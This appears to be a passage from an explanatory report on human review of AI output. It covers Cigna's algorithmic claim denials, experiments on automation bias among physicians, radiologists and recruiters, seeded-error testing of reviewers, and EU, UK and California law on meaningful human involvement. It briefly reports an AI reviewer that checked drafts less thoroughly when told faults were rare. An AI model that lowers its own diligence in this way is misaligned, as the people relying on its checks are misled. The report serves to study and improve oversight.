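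Cigna's other replies are mostly about how little harm the process does. After patients sued, Cigna (2023) said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Cigna also says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that the denials are less than 1% of all its claims. These are good reasons to think the stakes per claim are low, but they don't show how long doctors spent, because the claims Cigna pays automatically don't need a doctor's time. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna also says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives them in batches of no more than 50, but this doesn't limit the number of batches.

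A lack of appeals would not show that Cigna's denials were right. In a document that ProPublica saw, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so most wrong denials would never come to light. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after he received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary. This one reversal isn't enough to estimate how often the denials were wrong.

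The lawsuit, which patients filed in California in July 2023, is still going. Their plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan. The judge considered only whether the patients' allegations, if true, could support a claim, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits but let some patients continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition.

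By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to let them argue between 29 October 2026 and 15 March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2-second figure is well sourced, but Cigna disputes it and no court has yet weighed the evidence.

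### Time for the rejected

Reviewers may also divide their time very unevenly. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on automated hiring, based on evidence from more than 30 employers. In the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the main finding is that many of these employers are probably making some decisions by software alone, without meaningful human involvement. (The legal meaning of that phrase comes up later, with the law on decisions about people.)

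According to a summary of the report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many of the employers described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how, in a single hiring round, a manager can weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but reject another candidate with a click after a low automated score. The manager is named as the decision-maker in both cases. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an employer may also automatically reject candidates below a set score before a recruiter can look at them.

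An average can hide how little time reviewers spend on the candidates they reject. Suppose a recruiter has ten hours to review 500 applications, an average of 72 seconds each. If she spends 20 minutes on each of the 20 most promising candidates, she has 200 minutes left for the other 480, or 25 seconds each. If she also takes an hour to write up her shortlist, that falls to 17.5 seconds. An employer should therefore calculate review time separately for the people it rejects, because they have the most to lose from a wrong score.

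Employers buy these tools to avoid reading every application, so they have a reason to limit the time spent on review. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement in every decision, which was most noticeable when employers were rejecting applicants.

The employers talked to the ICO voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. These volunteers may well be more careful than most employers, so the report can't show how common the problem is nationally. It does show that an employer can sincerely but mistakenly believe that people are making its decisions.

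### Why more requests can mean less scrutiny

The time formula treats the last item in a session like the first, so it overstates how much a reviewer can check properly. The agency's account manager makes a decision every ten seconds for three hours. By the final hour, with 360 posts still to go, she is likely to be tired and to want to finish. A tired reviewer tends to read less closely and to take the easiest action, which in most tools is clicking approve.

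Attention also fades in people who aren't especially tired. Psychologists have known since studies of radar operators in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them over time, often within the first half hour. The decline may be slower for reviewers, because posts are more varied than a radar screen. But the most important similarity is that nearly everything they see is fine. With a 1% fault rate, a reviewer reads about 99 good posts for every bad one, and each good post gives her slightly more reason to expect another. A better AI model makes this worse in one respect. If the fault rate drops to 0.1%, fewer faults reach her, but she may see only one in a thousand posts and get very little practice at spotting them. The next section covers experiments on how many faults reviewers miss.

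More approval requests make both problems worse and leave less time for each item. Suppose the dental practice's office manager has half an hour a month to review thirty posts, or a minute each. After the mistake with the expired discount, the owner asks her to approve every hashtag list, image crop and comment reply as well. She now has 120 requests to review in the same half hour, or 15 seconds each. The new requests are nearly all harmless, so she learns to click through them, and the post about whitening prices looks much like the rest. The log would contain four times as many approvals, but the practice would be more likely to publish a wrong price.

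The owner could avoid this by giving the manager two hours to review instead of half an hour. Extra requests reduce the attention each one gets only if the total review time stays fixed, but it usually does, because the customer bought the tool to save time. Claude Code's users seem to fit this pattern, since they reject its occasional plans far more often than its routine commands.

If items arrive faster than reviewers can check them, a backlog builds up. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government about AI agents that interact with one another, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them. They offer it as a category of risk rather than a measurement. For example, if an agency's tools draft 60 posts a day and its reviewer can properly check 40, she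 is 100 posts behind after a five-day week and 400 behind after four weeks.

The agency can hire another reviewer, draft fewer posts or let some go out late. Otherwise, the reviewer can speed up, but cutting her time per post by a third, from 90 seconds to 60, only keeps pace with new posts. She has to go faster still to clear the backlog. If the tool approves posts automatically when no one responds, as Amazon's does after 14 days, it will publish the backlog without her review.

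## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve faulty output because she trusts the machine. This automation bias doesn't show up in timesheets or approval logs, but researchers have measured it in experiments.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output. The dental practice's office manager would make one if she approved a post with the wrong price for whitening because she assumed the tool had looked it up. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the tool highlighted doubtful claims in yellow, the manager might skim the rest and overlook a wrong date that it hadn't highlighted.

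An early study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), tested volunteers in simulated flights. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Volunteers without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events when it failed to prompt them, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the study's argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

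In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, can affect teams, and persists despite training and instructions. They attributed it largely to people turning their attention elsewhere when they trust a machine. The review predates language models, so newer experiments are needed to show whether the same holds for people who review AI drafts.

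Automation bias can make reviewers miss errors even when they have time to check. A manager with ten seconds per post misses a wrong price because she can't check it, but with ten minutes she may still miss it because she doesn't think she needs to check. Time pressure might make the bias worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes conflicting findings and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

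A reviewer may also miss an error because they don't know the right answer. To rule this out, Goddard and colleagues (2012) proposed counting only cases in which a person first gives a correct answer and then switches to the machine's wrong one. This works for diagnoses, but people who review drafts rarely write down their own answer first. Most experiments therefore either compare people who received good output with people who received bad output, or count the errors that reviewers missed.

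### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles everyday review of AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit every draft before "sending" it.

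On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed any given faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, so asking reviewers whether they trust a tool is a poor way to find out whether they catch its errors.

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. They missed the errors in about 67% of them, so they must often have edited a faulty draft without fixing the error. An approval log would record those drafts as edited by a doctor, which looks like careful review.

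The experiment was small, with 80 chances to catch an error, and no real patient depended on the replies. It had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't separate automation bias from haste or gaps in knowledge. But the cause matters less to a patient, who would receive the wrong answer in any of these cases.

Clinicians are more selective about AI drafts in real clinics than in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots had to edit nearly all drafts before sending them. Fewer faulty drafts may therefore reach patients than the simulation suggests. But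 staff may reject a draft because it is too long, or edit its tone while leaving a wrong dose in place. These findings don't show how many errors remained in the messages they sent.

A randomised trial from the same year did have a comparison group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

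The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases had faulty advice, so the gap on those cases would be about 28 points if the errors did no harm on the other cases.

Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since the physicians had 12.5 minutes per patient. They were also free to ignore the advice, though about 70% of both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from help that only the group with good advice received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

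### Mammograms the AI got wrong

Experiments with mammograms can separate the two kinds of error, because researchers know which images show cancer and what the AI marked. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested errors of commission. In the experiment, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

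*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The researchers had made up the AI's suggestions, and an AI that is wrong 30% of the time would be unusually bad, so these figures can't predict error rates in a hospital.

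*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested errors of omission with a commercial AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers without the AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

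When the AI raised a false alarm, however, the readers did better with it than alone, correctly clearing 39% of those women compared with 21%. They were willing to dismiss the AI's marks but often missed what it had left unmarked. This is a problem for review tools that highlight doubtful passages, because a reviewer can easily judge a highlighted claim and still overlook the one beside it.

The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, though the differences were small. Readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second on cases where the AI had missed a cancer, compared with 0.47 without AI. This was a pilot study with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

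### Recruiters with a better AI

A more accurate AI can give people less reason to look for its mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of maths skills, so he knew the right answers. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was.

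In his model, reviewers might relax because doing so can be a sensible choice. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and the effort of checking an application is equivalent to 0.2. She gains from checking a recommendation with a 25% chance of being wrong, but not one with a 15% chance. An office manager has even less reason to check if her tool is wrong 1% of the time and somebody else bears the loss.

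The results below exclude a group with a perfect AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated the shares of correct decisions from Dell'Acqua's estimates.

| AI assistance | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | – | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 30 seconds | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 19 seconds | 74% | 74.4% |

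The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed more of its advice. They had enough time, with an hour for the whole task, or about 82 seconds per application.

The evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions is weaker, though people often cite the experiment as proof of it. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted confidence, recruiters with the weaker AI did better, at the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05). Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

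He also points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI. They overruled it often enough that they were right 74% of the time. More attention would not necessarily have helped, because the recruiters seem to have known little about the candidates that the AI didn't.

### Where reviewers do better

People don't always defer to AI. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), who came from the US Military Academy and the general public, made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, and its design may have made participants less likely to defer, because they had already committed to an answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people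 are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision before forming their own. People who review AI drafts nearly always see the AI's version first.

Some doctors also catch most of a machine's errors in real practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of a computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They presumably corrected the rest, a far better result than in the patient-message simulation, but 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

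Radiologists can be more suspicious of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also made more corrections when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI.

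This extra suspicion mostly helped them reject the AI's false alarms. With human and AI first readers combined, the reviewers reversed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). The pattern resembles the one in the NHS experiment. The authors' affiliations include Hera-MI, which makes the AI, but the results were unfavorable to its product, since final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first.

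AI can also improve a whole screening programme. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%. False alarms were no more common in the AI group.

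This result is compatible with automation bias because it covers all cancers, including those the AI got right. In the example below, 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 85 of them. Readers find 71% of the other 15 cancers without AI and 39% with it, as in the NHS experiment. The figures for flagged cancers are invented so that the totals roughly match the Swedish trial.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
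|---|---|---|
| 85 cancers the AI flags | 63 | 75 |
| 15 cancers the AI misses | 11 | 6 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

Women as a group are better off with the AI, even though the readers catch only about half as many of its misses as before. The second row is the relevant test of a human review clause, because such a clause is about the AI's mistakes.

The Swedish programme also had advantages that most customers lack:

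- Its reviewers were trained radiologists who could judge each image for themselves. An office manager can't judge most clinical claims.
- The researchers recorded cancers that appeared between screenings, so they could count what the reviewers had missed. Few businesses look for errors in posts after publication.
- The AI scored each woman's risk, and two radiologists read the highest-risk images while one read the rest. In a typical approval queue, a post about pregnancy gets the same glance as a post about the practice's new chairs.

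*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the stronger of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the stronger one when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. A 2024 trial of 50 physicians fits this pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

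These results fit the case for review by someone with local knowledge. But the dental practice can find out how well its own manager catches errors only by testing the manager, not from an average of other people's experiments.

### Running a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, someone puts known faults into the review queue and counts how many the reviewers stop. Suppose the marketing agency with 36 dental clients wants to test the account manager who approves its 1,080 posts a month.

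**Choosing the faults.** The planted faults should resemble those the AI makes, which the agency can collect from past corrections and clients' complaints. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, researchers planted types of error that experts had listed as common in real documents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used ordinary faults such as an out-of-date figure, another company's figure or two swapped digits. The agency's equivalents would be an expired discount, another practice's price and a wrong phone number.

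Some of the faults should be omissions, such as a discount post that leaves out "new patients only". Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may not miss exactly the same errors, but any reader has less to notice when a sentence is missing than when it is wrong.

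The list should also include faults the reviewer isn't expecting. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and about 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. An account manager looking for wrong prices could similarly overlook a photo of the wrong dentist.

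A clumsily planted error can make a reviewer stop at a sentence without noticing that it is false. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters checked 50 contradictions that an AI had planted in research papers and found that 34% didn't flow with the surrounding sentences. Changing one number or deleting one phrase usually avoids this problem.

Reviewers should not be able to tell seeded posts from real ones. Each seeded post should replace a real one in the ordinary queue, with the same layout and deadline. The agency should spread the seeded posts across the session so that some come late, when the reviewer is tired. Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of seeded posts. It is fair to tell reviewers that tests happen from time to time, as long as they don't know when.

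A post seeded with an error must not reach the public, even if the reviewer approves it. The agency therefore needs a block that works whatever the reviewer does, and should test it on a harmless post first. This is especially important in tools that publish automatically after a deadline. Afterwards, somebody has to restore the original post and approve it, since the reviewer judged a different version. In hiring or medicine, testers should use fictional people so that no real applicant or patient is affected.

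The agency should decide in advance what counts as catching an error. A reviewer should get credit for rejecting the post or correcting the error, but not for fixing a comma and leaving the wrong price.

If the account manager catches 14 of 40 seeded faults, her catch rate is 35%. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because if 1% of posts are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and catches no faults. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes the same point about medical AI that does well on common cells but misses the rare ones that determine a diagnosis.

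The agency should also count how many error-free posts the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer could reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting everything, which would be no use to the clients.

### How certain is the result?

Forty faults are only a sample, and the account manager might have caught a few more or fewer of a different forty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With *p* for the measured catch rate, *n* for the number of seeded faults and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

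> [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 out of 40, the interval runs from about 22% to 50%. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that the account manager misses at least half of such faults, but it can't tell whether she catches a quarter of them or nearly half. With 140 out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 30% to 40%. Even 40 out of 40 would be compatible with a true catch rate of 91%.

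The agency can use this to estimate how many faulty posts reach the public. If 1% of its 1,080 monthly posts are faulty, the tool produces about 11 faulty posts a month. At a catch rate of 35%, seven of them get through, and the interval gives a range of roughly five to eight.

The formula treats each seed as an independent trial, so the true uncertainty is greater if many seeds contain the same kind of fault or were reviewed during one afternoon when the reviewer was performing poorly. A single catch rate can also hide differences between kinds of fault. If the account manager catches 12 of 20 wrong prices and 2 of 20 wrong clinical claims, the combined rate is 35%, but the agency needs to know the separate rates of 60% and 10%.

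### Rare faults and heavy seeding

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with a search task similar to airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Part of the explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they don't expect to find anything. An AI reviewer can do the same. In *Counting the Bandages*, one checked drafts of which 30% were faulty, and it made on average 7.2 fewer lookups when the researchers told it that only 3% were. Boredom can't explain the drop, so the expectation alone was enough to reduce checking. The reviewer caught every fault when it made nine lookups per draft and about a third of them when it made one.

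A reviewer's suspicions are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose something seems odd to the account manager in 60% of faulty posts and 5% of sound ones. If 20% of posts are faulty, three-quarters of the posts that seem odd are faulty, so she soon learns to investigate. If 1% are faulty, only about one in nine of the posts that seem odd is faulty, and she learns that her suspicions are usually wrong. She may then approve a post with a wrong price that she would have checked if faults were more common.

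A test with many seeds therefore changes the behavior it measures. If the agency put all 40 seeds into one month's posts, the share of faulty posts would rise from 1% to nearly 5%, and the account manager would become more alert and probably do better than usual. With ten seeds a month for four months, the share would rise only to about 2%. The slower test gives a more realistic figure, but her habits may change in the meantime.

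Most of the experiments on reviewers had a far higher share of faulty items than an ordinary review queue. The share was 22% in the patient-message simulation, 30% in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and 50% for the physicians in Pakistan who received bad advice. Reviewers might do worse in daily work for that reason alone. But participants in a simulation know that nobody will be hurt, so they may try less hard than they would at work.

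With one seed among its thirty posts each month, the dental practice would need more than three years to reach 40 seeds. It could instead put ten seeds into a single batch and treat the result as a rough best case. If the manager catches only two of the ten, the practice has good reason to worry about an ordinary month, even though the interval for the manager's catch rate runs from about 6% to 51%.

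### Finding out why reviewers miss faults

A low catch rate doesn't reveal its cause, and the causes call for different responses. The agency can look for the cause by repeating the test with new seeds and changing one condition at a time:

| Change | Likely problem if the catch rate rises |
|---|---|
| Give the reviewer three times as long | Lack of time |
| Put each client's current prices and clinical facts beside the post | Lack of information |
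| Ask her to write down the correct price and date before she sees the draft | Automation bias |

The last change borrows from the military academy experiment, in which participants gave their own answer first. It also forces the reviewer to look up the facts, so better information might explain part of any rise in the errors she catches. To separate the two effects, the agency can compare it with a test in which she has the same facts beside the post but doesn't write anything down.

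If none of the changes helps, the reviewer may lack the expertise to recognise the fault. If an account manager has ten minutes and the right leaflet but still approves a false claim about anaesthetics, a dentist probably needs to check such claims.

These comparisons are convincing only if the difference is fairly large. If the account manager catches 14 of 40 faults in the ordinary test and 20 of 40 with extra time, the improvement could easily be due to chance. If she catches 30 of 40 with extra time, the extra time almost certainly helped.

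## Comparing the review with the law on decisions about people

Suppose the dental practice advertises for a receptionist, 200 people apply, and an AI tool scores them. Somebody can miss out on the job because of a wrong score, and several laws have special rules for such decisions. In the EU, the UK and California, those rules don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if that person agreed with the software's rejection of the applicant.

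Firms therefore gain by claiming that a person decided. In the EU, they avoid a ban that has a few exceptions. In the UK, they avoid having to provide a set of safeguards. In California, they avoid having to notify people and let many of them opt out. The rest of privacy law still applies.

### What the claim is worth

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. Software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers'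 original complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed, and much of the dispute is about whether a person took part in the decisions. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says that in 2021 only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings.

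Many firms avoid the question by calling their systems "decision support". According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers that solely automated decisions are rare because people stay involved in many of these systems. But its recruitment report from the same month found that many employers who said human involvement kept their decisions from being solely automated were probably wrong. The ICO also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output, but this figure is also self-reported.

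A vendor's clause requiring its customer to review every score can't settle the matter either, because the legal tests concern what the customer's staff actually do. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in advertising, tells organisations to get evidence from suppliers about their controls and not to rely on "labels or contract-based assurances alone".

### The EU's ban and the SCHUFA judgment

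Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate people or predict something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of such decisions, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention, so hiring for the practice's receptionist job would qualify.

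Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces legal limits on automated decisions about people to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

EU regulators interpret Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm can still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

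The firm must also explain the logic of its automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. Rijo notes that a firm that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm could have tried to avoid it by employing someone to click "confirm". The EU's privacy regulators tried to close this gap in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

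Guidelines don't bind courts, but at least one court has taken a similar approach. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers was little more than symbolic. This case is more useful than the 2026 fine for judging review, because Uber had a review step and the court assessed its substance.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to people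 with low scores.

The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant could then be unable to get an explanation from either company.

If the score is itself the decision, a loan officer reviews it only after the software has made it. She can still help the applicant, but her sign-off doesn't exempt the score from Article 22. The Court didn't say how closely a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

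The judgment was about credit, but the same reasoning might apply to a vendor of hiring scores if employers nearly always follow them. That would depend largely on the vendor's role, since SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, while many vendors process applications on the employer's instructions. Still, a human review clause may not protect a vendor that sells scores if its customers rarely depart from those scores.

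The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing article remains in force for now.

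### The UK's safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. If a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22C requires the firm to:

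- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations about it
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest it

Some restrictions remain. For example, a firm can use health data in such a decision only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

A UK firm now gains less by pretending that a person decided, because it no longer needs that claim to make most automated decisions lawful. The dental practice can openly let software reject applicants if it provides the safeguards and follows the rest of data protection law. An employer that wants to avoid answering applicants' questions still has a reason to claim human involvement.

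The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance of 31 March, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. A person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
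- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the software found the problem. Designing the system doesn't count, because the designer works long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Entering data for the software to judge doesn't count either.

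The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. This is stricter than marketing posts require, since the agency's account manager could reasonably spend most of her three hours on the 80 riskiest of 1,080 posts. But if a recruiter reads 80 of 1,080 applications and lets the software decide the rest, 1,000 people have received an automated decision.

The review must also happen before the firm applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. The ICO wants firms to record how the reviewer was involved.

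All of this guidance is still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). A list of ICO guidance in development gave "Winter 2026" for the final version, and on 13 November the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare that code (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making*, 2026).

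Ministers can also change the test by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, under which particular kinds of case do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement. The *Data Protection Act 2018* gives them the same power over decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has put its test into the rules themselves. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must meet three conditions:

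- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition is about what the reviewer does. A manager who has full authority and is certified in the software, but clicks "approve" without looking, is not involved under this definition.

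California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that uses the technology for one of these decisions has to tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. Human review can take the business outside the rules altogether. If it doesn't, the business can still avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

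The regulator finalised the rules on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September. According to Rijo, the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. California's privacy law mostly covers businesses with large revenues or a lot of personal data, so a small dental practice would probably be exempt.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit assessment and similar purposes. A hiring tool that profiles applicants stays high-risk however carefully someone reviews its scores, so an employer can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by adding a reviewer.

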